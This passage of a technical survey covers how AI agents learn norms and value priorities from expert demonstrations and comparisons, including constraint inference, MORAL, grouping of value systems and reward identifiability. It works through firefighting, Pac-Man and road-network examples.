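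Kasenberg and Scheutz learn the weights from a list of possible norms and a set of demonstrations. For each combined state in the demonstrations, they treat every action the demonstrator took at least once as permissible and equally likely. They compare this distribution with a policy that makes actions exponentially less likely as their expected violation cost rises. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the relative entropy between the two distributions, a measure of how far one is from the other.

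Treating all observed actions as equally likely discards information about how often the expert took them. Suppose a firefighter waits for equipment in 99 conflicts like the one above and enters unprepared in one. The algorithm treats both actions as permissible and finds weights that make them equally good, which puts $w_E$ at 0.41. It would produce the same estimate for a firefighter who chose each action half the time. This is a serious weakness for learning from real professionals, who sometimes lapse.

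The test used a 3 × 3 grid in which 80% of moves succeeded. The agent started in the bottom-left cell. One norm required it to be in the top-left cell at every step, and another required it to stay out of the cell in between. As the relative weight on avoiding the middle cell increased, the agent took longer detours, until it stopped trying to reach the top-left cell. For each of four pairs of weights, the learner received ten episodes of ten steps. Its list of possible norms also included the opposites of the two norms, which the demonstrator did not hold.

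| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Recovered weights | Demonstrator's behaviour | Policy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 | Goes straight through the bad cell | Exactly |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | Goes through the centre | Exactly |
| 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | Goes around the right-hand side | Exactly |
| 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | Ignores the good cell | Not in every state |

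In the last case, the algorithm assigned the remaining 0.066 to a norm of avoiding the good cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that a setting of the algorithm was responsible. But the error also illustrates an ambiguity, since an agent that never goes somewhere may be following a norm against going there or may not think it worth the risk.

They call the method impractical for real systems because its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. At every step, the planner considers each combination of norms to suspend, so five norms give 32 combinations and twenty give more than a million. Correcting the counting problem above by writing a separate norm for each trapped person would quickly make the planner too slow.

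A department that already knows which rules come first need not infer their order. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), the user divides requirements into hard and soft ones and arranges them in a graph. The program uses the graph to rank demonstrations, and when someone breaks a hard requirement, it penalises only the states where that happens. This makes bad demonstrations useful. But the formula that weights the requirements uses only their order. Three requirements in a chain get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 whatever they are about, so the user gets exact trade-offs after specifying only an order.

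### Switching between a duty and a goal

Policy orchestration uses separate policies for the constraint and the goal. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) tested it on the video game Pac-Man. Eating ghosts normally earns points, but the researchers wanted the agent to learn from demonstrations not to eat them.

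In a Pac-Man experiment, an agent whose reward heavily penalised eating ghosts, and which acted randomly 3% of the time, generated 100 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning recovered a reward with a large negative weight on eating ghosts. An agent trained on that reward ate 0.03 ghosts per game and had an average score of 1,269. A second agent, trained on the ordinary rules of the game, averaged 1,676.

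A contextual bandit then chose which policy to follow at each step. A bandit is a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results which works best. A contextual bandit bases its choice on the situation, in this case the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man could eat. Its reward was a weighted sum of how well each step served the constraint and how well it served the game, with weight $\lambda$ on the constraint. Both measures included the expected value of what followed.

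For moderate values of $\lambda$, the bandit learned the sensible rule of using the constraint-following policy whenever a ghost was edible and the points-seeking policy at all other times. An observer can see which policy is in use, though not necessarily why that policy takes a particular action.

The agent ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or lower and almost none when it was above 0.22. We would expect such a jump when an agent uses a weighted sum to choose between a few distinct ways of playing. It would be worrying in a fire service, where a small change to one number could make an agent ignore a rule that firefighters nearly always follow.

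Noothigattu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ themselves, so the demonstrations taught the agent the constraint but not how much weight to give it. They suggested future work on learning $\lambda$ from demonstrations and handling demonstrators who follow different versions of a norm. The later work on intention switching infers from behaviour when an expert changes aims, but it does not separate duties from goals. Eight years after the Pac-Man experiment, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still list readable, context-dependent priorities among the work that remains.

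### Inferring limits from what experts never do

The Pac-Man agent learned its constraint as a large penalty, which a large enough reward could outweigh. Constraint inference looks for limits that no reward can outweigh, using the actions that are missing from a record. An action may be missing because it is forbidden, because it is useless, like evacuating an empty building, or because the occasion for it seldom arises.

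To tell these cases apart, one needs a prediction of what the expert would do without the prohibition. Suppose a maximum-entropy model of a firefighter's priorities predicts that, if entry without ready equipment were allowed, they would do it in a fraction $p$ of the incidents where it was possible. Forbidding it removes those trajectories and makes each remaining one more likely by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. After $n$ such incidents without an unprepared entry, the prohibition explains the record better by a factor of

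$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^n.$$

For a firefighter who otherwise shows a strong preference for quick rescue, $p$ might be 0.6, and five incidents give a factor of about 98. For a cautious colleague with a $p$ of 0.05, the same five incidents give a factor of only 1.3. If the action is useless, $p$ is close to 0 and its absence is almost no evidence of a prohibition. If the situation never arose, $n$ is 0 and there is no evidence. The best evidence for a prohibition therefore comes from people with a strong reason to break it, and is stronger if experts with different priorities all comply.

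The factor is never below 1, so a learner that only tried to fit the record would forbid everything the experts had not done. Researchers in automated driving face the same difficulty. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) learns readable rules that pair a condition with an expected action, such as stopping when approaching a stop sign. All its demonstrations show correct driving, so a rule that permits everything fits them perfectly, and so does one that permits only the exact behaviour on record. The data alone are not enough to determine where the true rule lies between these extremes. To compensate for the lack of bad examples, the method uses regularisation, meaning extra terms in the training objective that favour some rules over others.

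The prediction $p$ also depends on weights that usually come from the same record, so a learner could explain the missing entries by either a prohibition or a very high weight on professionalism. These explanations predict different behavior only when breaking the rule gains enough to outweigh the loss in professionalism. In the earlier example, breaking the rule lowers professionalism by 0.5. A firefighter with a weight of 0.8 on professionalism would obey the rule when breaking it gained 1 on proximity, but not when it gained 4. A firefighter who treats the rule as absolute would obey it both times. Such cases are rare in ordinary records, but a training exercise could create them.

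Mistakes in the demonstrations complicate this further. A single accidental violation would rule out a strict limit, so a usable method must allow for occasional violations and specify how many are enough to reject a rule.

### Learning exceptions from judged cases

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who work on machine ethics, avoid some of these difficulties by learning from judgements about cases instead of from behaviour. Their approach starts from *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ethicists judge which of two actions is right in each case, and a program searches for a general principle that agrees with their judgements. The principle is stated in terms of the duties that each action satisfies or violates.

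Suppose a patient refuses a treatment, and the doctor can either accept this or raise the matter again. Ethicists might say that the doctor should accept a well-informed refusal even if the harm is severe, and a confused refusal if the harm is slight, but should raise the matter again if the patient is confused and the harm is severe. The program could learn that exception as a rule with two conditions. A weighted sum could fit these cases too, but unlike the rule, it would let a sufficiently severe harm outweigh a fully informed refusal.

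Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that this method is unusual because it learns a form of duty rather than a utilitarian score. They object that the learned principles may not match values people hold, and that the method assumes everyone shares the same preferences. The second objection matters less for a profession with an agreed code than for society at large. Because the method learns from judgements, a common bad habit does not automatically become a norm. However, ethicists judge cases on paper, and a principle that seems right there may be hard to apply in a smoke-filled corridor with poor information.

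### Which form for which rule

If a code states an absolute prohibition, the department should specify it directly as a limit on actions. Inferring it from behaviour adds uncertainty about something the profession has already decided. Constraint inference is more useful for finding unwritten rules or checking whether people follow the written ones. Someone in authority should confirm any rule it finds before that rule becomes binding.

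Temporal logic suits duties about order, such as reporting before entering, and a handful of such norms should be manageable despite the computation required. Weighted scores remain better for goods that come in degrees, and fixed weights are a sensible starting point. A department should add a context only if it improves predictions on incidents the learner has not seen, and only after checking that the scores themselves are not causing the errors.

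Exceptions are harder to learn from records because they are rare. A service might have one justified unprepared entry in several years, among others that were mistakes, and the recorded actions could look identical. Asking experienced officers to judge hypothetical cases is likely to be more informative, especially if the cases differ in only one circumstance at a time.

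## Learning from professionals who disagree

A department that wants to learn from experience will have records from many firefighters, whose priorities may differ. The simplest approach is to pool the records and fit one reward to all of them.

Suppose one firefighter always follows the cautious protocol at moderate fires, a bolder colleague always chooses the quick rescue, and the department has 50 records from each. Under the maximum-entropy model, the weight on professionalism that best fits these records is 0.64, at which the two protocols have equal reward. The model therefore predicts that each firefighter will choose either protocol with 50% probability, which is wrong for both. More records with the same even split would not change the estimate. If the bolder firefighter had attended 80 of the 100 fires, the estimate would fall to 0.21, so the department's apparent values would depend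 on the duty roster.

Copying the pooled actions doesn't avoid the problem. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano et al., 2026) proves that a policy cloned from several Pareto-optimal experts can do worse than some other policy on every objective, however much data it has. In the paper's counterexample, the cloned policy falls short on each objective by at least a third of the highest possible total.

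The loss comes from mixing the experts' actions state by state. A clone might enter blind like the bold firefighter, suffer the injury, and then stop to assess like the cautious one. Even a milder mixture scores lower than it could. A clone that picks one of the two protocols at random at the start of each fire and sticks to it averages 0.65 for professionalism and 0.43 for proximity. Under the published rules, containing the fire twice, evacuating everyone and then putting out the rest scores higher on both, at 0.73 and 0.48.

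Sheebaelhamd and colleagues instead train one clone per expert and pool only part of the data. Their algorithm finds the states in which two experts acted differently. Each clone learns from its own expert's records in those states and from everyone's records in the rest. This works because Pareto-optimal policies tend to overlap. One can get from any such policy to a neighbouring one by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the Pareto front. The data needed from each expert then grows with the number of disputed states rather than the total number of states. That would help a fire service in which nobody has a long record, but the method still doesn't identify anyone's priorities.

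### One reward for each expert

*MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns a separate reward from each expert and determines afterwards how to combine them.

To learn each reward, they use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that learns to imitate the expert. The other, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. It estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

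$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ becomes the learned reward. For each action, the policy earns $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. It therefore does best by favouring actions with a high $f$ without becoming too predictable, the same balance that the maximum-entropy model assumes. When the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and $e^{f(s,a)}$ equals $\pi(a\mid s)$. Actions that the expert takes often then have a high $f$, and actions that the expert avoids have a low one.

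This method needs no list of values and no grounding, but the result is harder to interpret because each entry in the reward vector belongs to a person instead of a value. If a cautious officer's reward has a weight of 0.7, the agent mostly follows that officer, but a reader can't tell from the weight what the officer cares about.

Combining rewards also differs from pooling records. Each expert's trajectories have probabilities proportional to the exponential of that expert's reward, so adding the weighted rewards multiplies the probabilities:

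$$P(\tau)\propto\prod_i p_i(\tau)^{w_i}.$$

(This form holds when actions have predictable effects. Peschl and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the best policy minimises the weighted sum of its divergences from the experts' distributions.)

Suppose a cautious expert would choose a cautious course 70% of the time, a middle course 25% and a bold course 5%, while a bold expert would choose them 5%, 25% and 70% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of records from each expert gives the middle course a probability of 25%. Averaging the two experts' rewards gives it 40%, because both find it tolerable, while each nearly rules out the other's favourite.

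### Finding the weights by asking

MORAL finds the weights by asking an expert to compare trajectories. At the start, every set of non-negative weights with a length of at most 1 is equally probable. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It trains the agent on the reward given by the average weights.
2. It shows the expert two of the agent's trajectories and asks which is better.
3. It updates the distribution over weights.

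The update is Bayes' rule, with the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability of each answer $q_t$:

$$p(\mathbf w\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)\propto p(\mathbf w)\prod_{t=1}^n p(q_t\mid\mathbf w).$$

For example, suppose the weight on the cautious expert is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, all equally likely, and the bold expert has the rest. One trajectory leads another by 2 points under the cautious expert's reward and trails it by 2 under the bold expert's. Its weighted lead is therefore −1, 0 or 1 point, and the probability that the officer answering will prefer it is 0.27, 0.50 or 0.73, respectively. If the officer prefers it, the probabilities of the three weights become 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49, and the average weight on the cautious expert rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

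The program chooses questions that should be informative whichever way the expert answers. For each possible answer, it calculates the average probability of the opposite answer, which measures how much of the current distribution that answer would remove. The smaller of these two amounts is the pair's score, and the program looks for the pair with the highest score. The pair in the example scores 0.5. If one trajectory led by 2 points under both rewards, the pair would score 0.12, since the same answer would be likely under every weighting.

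As printed, this criterion also gives two identical trajectories a score of 0.5, the highest possible, although comparing them provides no information. In their appendix, Peschl and colleagues use a slightly different likelihood to sample the weights. Identical trajectories would score 0 under that likelihood, so using it to choose questions as well would fix the problem.

The scale of the rewards matters too. If one expert's reward had very large values, a single answer could rule out most of the weights. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each reward by the average total that the corresponding imitation policy earns.

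### People to save and a fire to fight

In the Emergency test, an agent and six lost people start at random positions on a 6 by 6 grid with a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent has 75 steps to escort people out. A hand-written reward gives 0.1 for each step at the extinguisher but nothing for helping people. MORAL learned the norm of helping people from 50 synthetic demonstrations by an agent trained to save as many people as possible.

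Peschl and colleagues answered the program's questions using a fixed rule, choosing the trajectory that saved more people or, if two saved the same number, the one with more time at the extinguisher. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.1 steps fighting the fire. Ten questions were enough for the agent to save everyone consistently, though it fought the fire less.

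For comparison, they trained an agent with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which fits a single reward network to comparisons. After 1,000 questions, the agent saved 5.62 people but spent only 12.3 steps on the fire.

MORAL had the advantage of starting this test with the demonstrations and a correct reward for firefighting. The other method had to learn about the fire from comparisons in which it mattered only when both trajectories saved the same number of people. The test also had only one demonstrator, so it shows that MORAL can add a learned norm to a known goal, but not how it handles experts who disagree.

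### Two demonstrators who disagree

The Delivery test includes a disagreement between two demonstrators. Its 16 by 16 grid contains twelve delivery points, twelve people who need help, twelve dirty tiles, and eight vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has only 50 steps, so it can't do everything. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, while both tried to avoid the vases. A hand-written reward covered deliveries.

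Peschl and colleagues ran the program with many target ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning, such as 3:1:1 or 1:2:3, and answered its questions by always choosing the trajectory closer to the target. After 25 questions, most agents came very close to their target ratios, and few did worse than another agent on all three goals. The second result matters because an agent could match a 3:1:1 ratio while doing very little of all three.

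The single-reward method used answers to 5,000 questions but matched the ratios only loosely. However, those answers favoured trajectories close to MORAL's earlier results, so the method could hardly have outperformed MORAL.

The program's choice of questions mattered. When questions were chosen at random, asking 50 gave a worse match than asking 25. Replacing one in ten answers with a random one sharply increased the error, though further random answers increased it less. Even with 30% random answers, well-chosen questions gave slightly better results than random questions with perfect answers. Real officers are unlikely to make purely random mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many errors a department could tolerate.

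To test the effect of hostile feedback, Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward, combined the rewards learned from the two demonstrators, and answered all 25 questions in favour of the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. The weights on the two rewards can't be negative, so if breaking a vase lowers both rewards, it lowers every combination of them.

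This protection works only if every reward in the mixture discourages the behaviour. In the main Delivery test, the hand-written reward ignored vases, and agents that gave it more weight broke more of them. A department could weaken a shared safety norm in the same way by adding a response-time target to its experts' rewards.

The same mechanism also preserves bad habits that the experts share, and the officer who answers the questions can't correct them by choosing weights. Hostile answers could still do harm where the experts differ, for instance by making the agent clean tiles while people wait for help.

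Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that learning a reward for every person becomes impractical in a large service, and they suggest learning one for each typical way of behaving instead. They also found that the learned rewards worked less well when they trained a new agent on them, which is a serious weakness for a method that depends on reusing rewards.

### Groups with different priorities

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues sort people into groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. All the groups share one grounding, but each has its own weights and a matching policy. A fire service might find, for example, that its firefighters fall into three groups, with professionalism weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

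Each person compares pairs of trajectories, first on each value and then overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their overall judgements, adjusts the weights and the shared grounding to improve the fit, and repeats. Fitting the grounding takes precedence, so that the algorithm can't account for a disagreement about priorities by distorting what professionalism means. People also compare trajectories from the policies during training, because a reward that fits a fixed set of comparisons may fail in situations that the agent reaches later.

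Two measures describe the quality of the grouping. Representativeness is the share of a person's overall comparisons that their group's value system agrees with, averaged across people. If the value system contradicts one firefighter on 4% of pairs and another on 8%, representativeness is 0.94. Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. Giving every person their own group would make high representativeness easy, but conciseness would be close to 0 if two people had nearly the same priorities. An earlier paper from the same project, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), notes that conciseness is undefined when there is only one group.

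The algorithm balances the two by minimising

$$\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}}.$$

### The grouped firefighters

The firefighter test used the 400-state building and the simulated firefighters described earlier, three for each of five value systems. Each firefighter had 200 trajectories, a fifth of them entirely random. The researchers drew 200 pairs from these for each value and another 200 for overall judgements, and kept half for testing.

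The researchers compared the full method with two others. One forms groups using only the fixed comparisons, with no further questions. The other, preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning, doesn't form groups, so they assigned each firefighter to the best of 15 evenly spaced sets of weights afterwards. The table gives averages over ten runs. Coherence is the share of single-value comparisons that the learned grounding gets right. Maximum utility loss is the most an agent's weighted total could fall if it had to use one of the learned policies instead of the best policy for its weights.

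| | Fixed comparisons | No grouping during learning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Coherence, professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Coherence, proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Conciseness | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| Maximum utility loss | 46.7 | 1.24 | 0.17 |

The full method was best at both learning the grounding and representing the firefighters. It found four groups in eight of the ten runs and all five in the other two, while the method without grouping usually found two or three.

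The last row is the most striking. The first two methods ranked nearly the same share of overall comparisons correctly, but the policies from fixed comparisons were useless, even though that method ranked 92% correctly. Incidents last at most 50 steps and a pointless action scores −1, so with a loss of 46.7 the agent probably does something pointless, or lies incapacitated, for almost the whole incident.

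The groups are less distinct than they might appear from the table. The two most similar groups disagree on about 5% of pairs (a conciseness of 0.049), while a typical firefighter disagrees with their own group on about 3%. In some runs, two groups with different weights had the same policy. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues suspect that different weights in this building often express nearly identical preferences. On average, 47% of the groups' weights led to policies exactly on the true Pareto front, though the losses were small.

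In the other test, a simulated car balanced reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The full method found four to six groups, although there were fourteen true value systems, and representativeness was 0.908.

The number of questions would be a bigger obstacle for a real department. According to the published settings for the firefighter test, the program asks 11 of the 15 firefighters about 300 pairs every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That is 88,000 pairs per firefighter on average, and each pair requires a judgement on each of the two values and an overall one. At half a minute per pair, a real firefighter would spend more than 700 hours answering. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would require fewer questions.

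### Limits that everyone observes

Professionals with different priorities may still follow the same prohibitions. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn these shared prohibitions and the individual preferences together, from demonstrations that aren't labeled by expert.

Their algorithm starts with a fixed number of expert types, each with its own weights, and repeats three steps. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type. It then refits each type's weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so that a trajectory with an 80% probability of belonging to a type counts for 0.8 in that type's estimate. Finally, it considers the states that no expert visited and forbids the one whose exclusion most increases the likelihood of all the demonstrations together. It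 continues until the gain falls below a threshold.

The algorithm sorts trajectories rather than people, so it could assign one firefighter's trajectories to different types. This makes it less useful for finding out which colleagues agree.

The test was a small grid of grass, rocks, ordinary ground and water, which no one could enter. Ten trajectories came from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The algorithm learned that each expert liked one terrain and disliked the other. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked some harmless cells that neither expert had visited.

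On a 5 by 5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all experts have the same goals. If each cell's constraint is either 0 or 1, an error of 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong cell out of 25, and 0.25 to about six.

Most of the improvement over the earlier methods must come from something other than modelling the disagreement. When Shah and colleagues ran their algorithm on the same mixed data with only one expert type, the error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two types. That difference is small given how much the results varied between runs. One likely reason it is small is that the candidates for forbidden states depend only on which states no expert visited, and those are the same however the algorithm sorts the experts.

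The restriction to unvisited states also makes the method fragile in a large workforce, because a single recorded violation is enough to make the algorithm miss a rule. If each of 40 firefighters has a 1% chance of a violation on record, there is a 33% chance that the algorithm misses the rule, even though nearly all of them follow it.

Shah and colleagues hope to apply the method to cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits such as toxicity but differ over how much quality of life they would give up to live longer. Someone would still have to choose the number of types in advance, and the right number is hard to know for real patients or professionals.

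### Who settles the trade-off?

In MORAL, a single expert answers the questions, and those answers determine how much weight each demonstrator gets. That may be acceptable if the expert has the authority to decide this, but a department might be tempted to split the questions among several officers. If two officers with opposite priorities took turns answering, the update would treat their answers as those of one inconsistent person and settle somewhere between their priorities, which is the same problem that pooled records have.

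Grouping avoids this by keeping the value systems separate. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) also keep them separate in *LEMUR*. They learn a reward from each teacher's comparisons and train a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. They don't learn the weights from feedback, and each stakeholder picks a policy from the set. This works well for a personal device, where each user can have a different policy. But a fire service often needs a single protocol, because people in a burning building can't choose which group of firefighters responds.

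Suppose a department has three cautious firefighters, who give professionalism a weight of 0.8, and two bold ones, who give it 0.2. The department must choose among four protocols for the moderate fire. The scores below come from the published rules.

| Protocol | Cautious firefighters | Bold firefighters | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain ×3, evacuate ×4 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Contain ×2, evacuate ×4, contain | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
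| Contain, evacuate ×4, contain, suppress | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Quick rescue | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

If the firefighters vote for their favourite protocol, three containments followed by evacuation wins by three votes to two. Maximizing their average score selects two containments before evacuation, and maximizing the least satisfied firefighter's score selects one. All three rules are reasonable ways to settle a disagreement, yet they select different protocols even when everyone's weights are known exactly. The last two rules also assume that one firefighter's score can be compared with another's.

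The majority of firefighters may not be the right authority anyway. The size of each group depends on whom the service has recruited and whose incidents it recorded. A large group could also have learned its priorities from a training programme that the service has since abandoned. Residents have a stake in the decision too, but these methods leave them out unless someone asks them to compare trajectories.

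*Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021), the master's thesis behind MORAL, separates the problem of translating human goals into a system from the question of which values the system should have. Peschl hopes that agents able to accommodate conflicting values will make the second question easier. Such agents can help by showing a department what each priority would lead to. But even a perfect account of how firefighters differ only describes their priorities, and whoever is responsible for the profession's code still has to decide which ones it should adopt.

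## Checking whether the inferred priorities are right

Before a department adopts anyone's priorities, it should check that the learner inferred them correctly. This is easy in a simulation, because the researchers chose the true weights. Nobody knows a real firefighter's true weights, so a department would have to rely on the other checks in this table.

| Check | What it compares | What it can miss |
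|---|---|---|
| Recovered weights | Inferred weights and true weights | Whether an error in the weights would change any decision |
| Matched behaviour | How often the learner and the expert take each action in each situation | Wrong weights that lead to the same actions |
| Predicted preferences | How the learner and the expert rank pairs of trajectories that the learner has not seen | Errors on close calls, if most of the pairs are easy |
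| Changed environment | What the learner and the expert do after the work itself has changed | Errors that matter only after some other change |

For matched behaviour, the average difference below 0.005 that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reported for their firefighters comes from this formula:

$$\frac{1}{|S\times A|}\sum_{s,a}\bigl|\hat\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\bigr|,$$

where $\mu$ counts the expert's visits and $\hat\mu$ the learner's. The average is small partly because a firefighter never reaches most combinations. The original building has 2,000 combinations (400 states times 5 actions), so an average of 0.005 adds up to a total difference of 10 visits in a 50-step incident. Each misplaced step counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so 5 of the 50 steps could be different. With the 8,400 combinations of the larger building, the same average would allow a difference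 of 42 visits, or 21 steps.

The true difference is probably much smaller, since the recovered weights were almost exact. The published chart's legend rounds the final error to two decimals, so "less than 0.005" may only mean that the error rounded to zero. The share of steps that differ would be a clearer measure, because it doesn't shrink when someone adds states to the model.

### Roads that save both time and fuel

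The inferred weights can be wrong even when the behaviour matches perfectly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found this in their second test, Roadworld, which uses 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. At the end of each segment, a driver chooses the next one until they reach the destination. The three values are sustainability (using little fuel), comfort, and efficiency (taking little time).

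Each road segment has a cost in fuel, discomfort and time, equal to its length times a rate that depends on the type of road. For a primary road, the rates are 12 for fuel, 30 for discomfort and 14 for time. For a residential street, they are 20, 1 and 67. The researchers then rescaled the three costs to make them comparable. They simulated ten drivers with known weights, each of whom always took the best route by those weights.

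The learner matched every driver's visits exactly, apart from ties between equally good routes. But for one driver, whose true weights were 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, it inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. This driver ignored fuel and gave speed twice the weight of comfort, but a reader of the inferred weights would think that the driver cared somewhat about fuel and almost as much about comfort as about speed.

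The average totals for several sets of weights show why the learner could not do better. A total closer to zero is better.

| Weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 (the driver) | −6.80 | −8.99 | −4.82 |
| 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 (as recovered) | −6.80 | −8.86 | −4.82 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (a second driver) | −6.80 | −8.99 | −4.82 |
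| 0.67, 0.33, 0 (a third driver) | −6.77 | −9.06 | −4.81 |

(Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the small gap in comfort between the first two rows to random starting points and tied routes.)

The three simulated drivers have very different priorities but take nearly the same routes. All three put about a third of their weight on comfort. Their routes therefore provide good evidence about comfort but almost none about how the rest divides between fuel and time. Across all ten drivers, the recovered weight on comfort was off by at most 0.08, while the weight on efficiency was off by as much as 0.22.

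Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain this by the correlation between the values, since faster roads tend to use less fuel. The correlation is imperfect, because by their figures a secondary road uses less fuel than a primary one but takes three and a half times as long. The drivers' perfect consistency probably matters too, because a driver who always takes the best route behaves the same way over a range of weights. The simulated firefighters chose with some randomness, so every change in their weights changed their behaviour a little, and the learner recovered those weights almost exactly.

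Comparisons between unseen trajectories did reveal a problem. For the driver who ignored fuel, the learner ranked 95.0% of random pairs correctly, the lowest of the ten, while the others ranged from 97.8% to 99.8%. In isolation, 95% would look fine, and most people would not guess that the learner had given a weight of 0.15 to a value the driver ignored.

A change to the roads could turn this error into a wrong prediction. Suppose the city opens a steep new road that saves 1 unit of time, uses 4 more units of fuel and is equally comfortable. The driver gains 0.67 by taking it. With the recovered weights, the new road gains 0.45 for time and loses 0.59 for fuel, so the learner would predict that the driver would stay on the old road. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not test their learner on altered roads or buildings.

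A department should be careful about treating an inferred weight as a measure of how much someone cares about a value. If two values nearly always favour the same actions, it is more honest to report their combined weight and the range of ways it could be divided between them. To narrow that range, the department needs demonstrations from situations in which the values conflict.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

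Correlated values are one instance of the general problem that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe the mildest form, in which the rewards differ only by an added constant or a positive scaling factor. They consider this unproblematic because the order of preferences stays the same.

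Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Along a trajectory, the terms cancel one another except for the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every trajectory from the same starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

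For example, let $\Phi$ be 1 when visibility is good and 0 when it is poor. With a discount factor of 0.7, assessing the scene in smoke now earns a bonus of 0.7, and every later step in good visibility gets a penalty of 0.3. Discounted to the time of the assessment, those penalties add up to 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.49 + …) = 0.7, which cancels the bonus. (If the incident ends, the last step must include the rest of the penalty.) The firefighter acts exactly as before, though someone who looked only at the score for assessing would think the firefighter valued it highly.

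Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity of this kind remains under the usual models of how people choose. They conclude that it is harmless if the reward is used in the environment where the learner inferred it, but this is not guaranteed in a new environment.

The shaped reward can go wrong in another building if the smoke is so thick that assessing doesn't improve visibility. If the learner stored the 0.7 bonus as part of the score for assessing, the agent can collect it repeatedly without ever receiving the later penalties. This limits the main advantage a reward is supposed to have over copied actions.

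Fixing the score for each value in advance removes most of this freedom. A learner that can adjust only the weights on the professionalism and proximity scores cannot add a separate bonus for visibility, unless that bonus is a combination of the two scores. This approach requires the scores themselves to be right. Observing people in varied conditions also helps, and Skalse and Abate cite a result by Cao and colleagues that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

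The same ambiguity makes it misleading to judge a learned reward by how close its numbers are to the true ones. Adding 10 to every score changes the numbers a lot but can make no difference in practice. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for assessing are almost the same number but lead to opposite choices if nothing else affects the decision. Skalse and Abate therefore use distances that bound the worst-case regret, which is the most someone could lose by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.

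### Preferences or bad planning?

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows roughly how well the firefighter plans. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is one line: take a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. A firefighter who assesses before going in could therefore be

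- someone who values professionalism and plans well
- someone who wants to be as unprofessional as possible and plans so badly that they always achieve the opposite
- someone who wants nothing and acts out of habit
- someone who, at each moment, wants only to do the exact thing they are doing

More observations cannot settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy and can predict every action perfectly.

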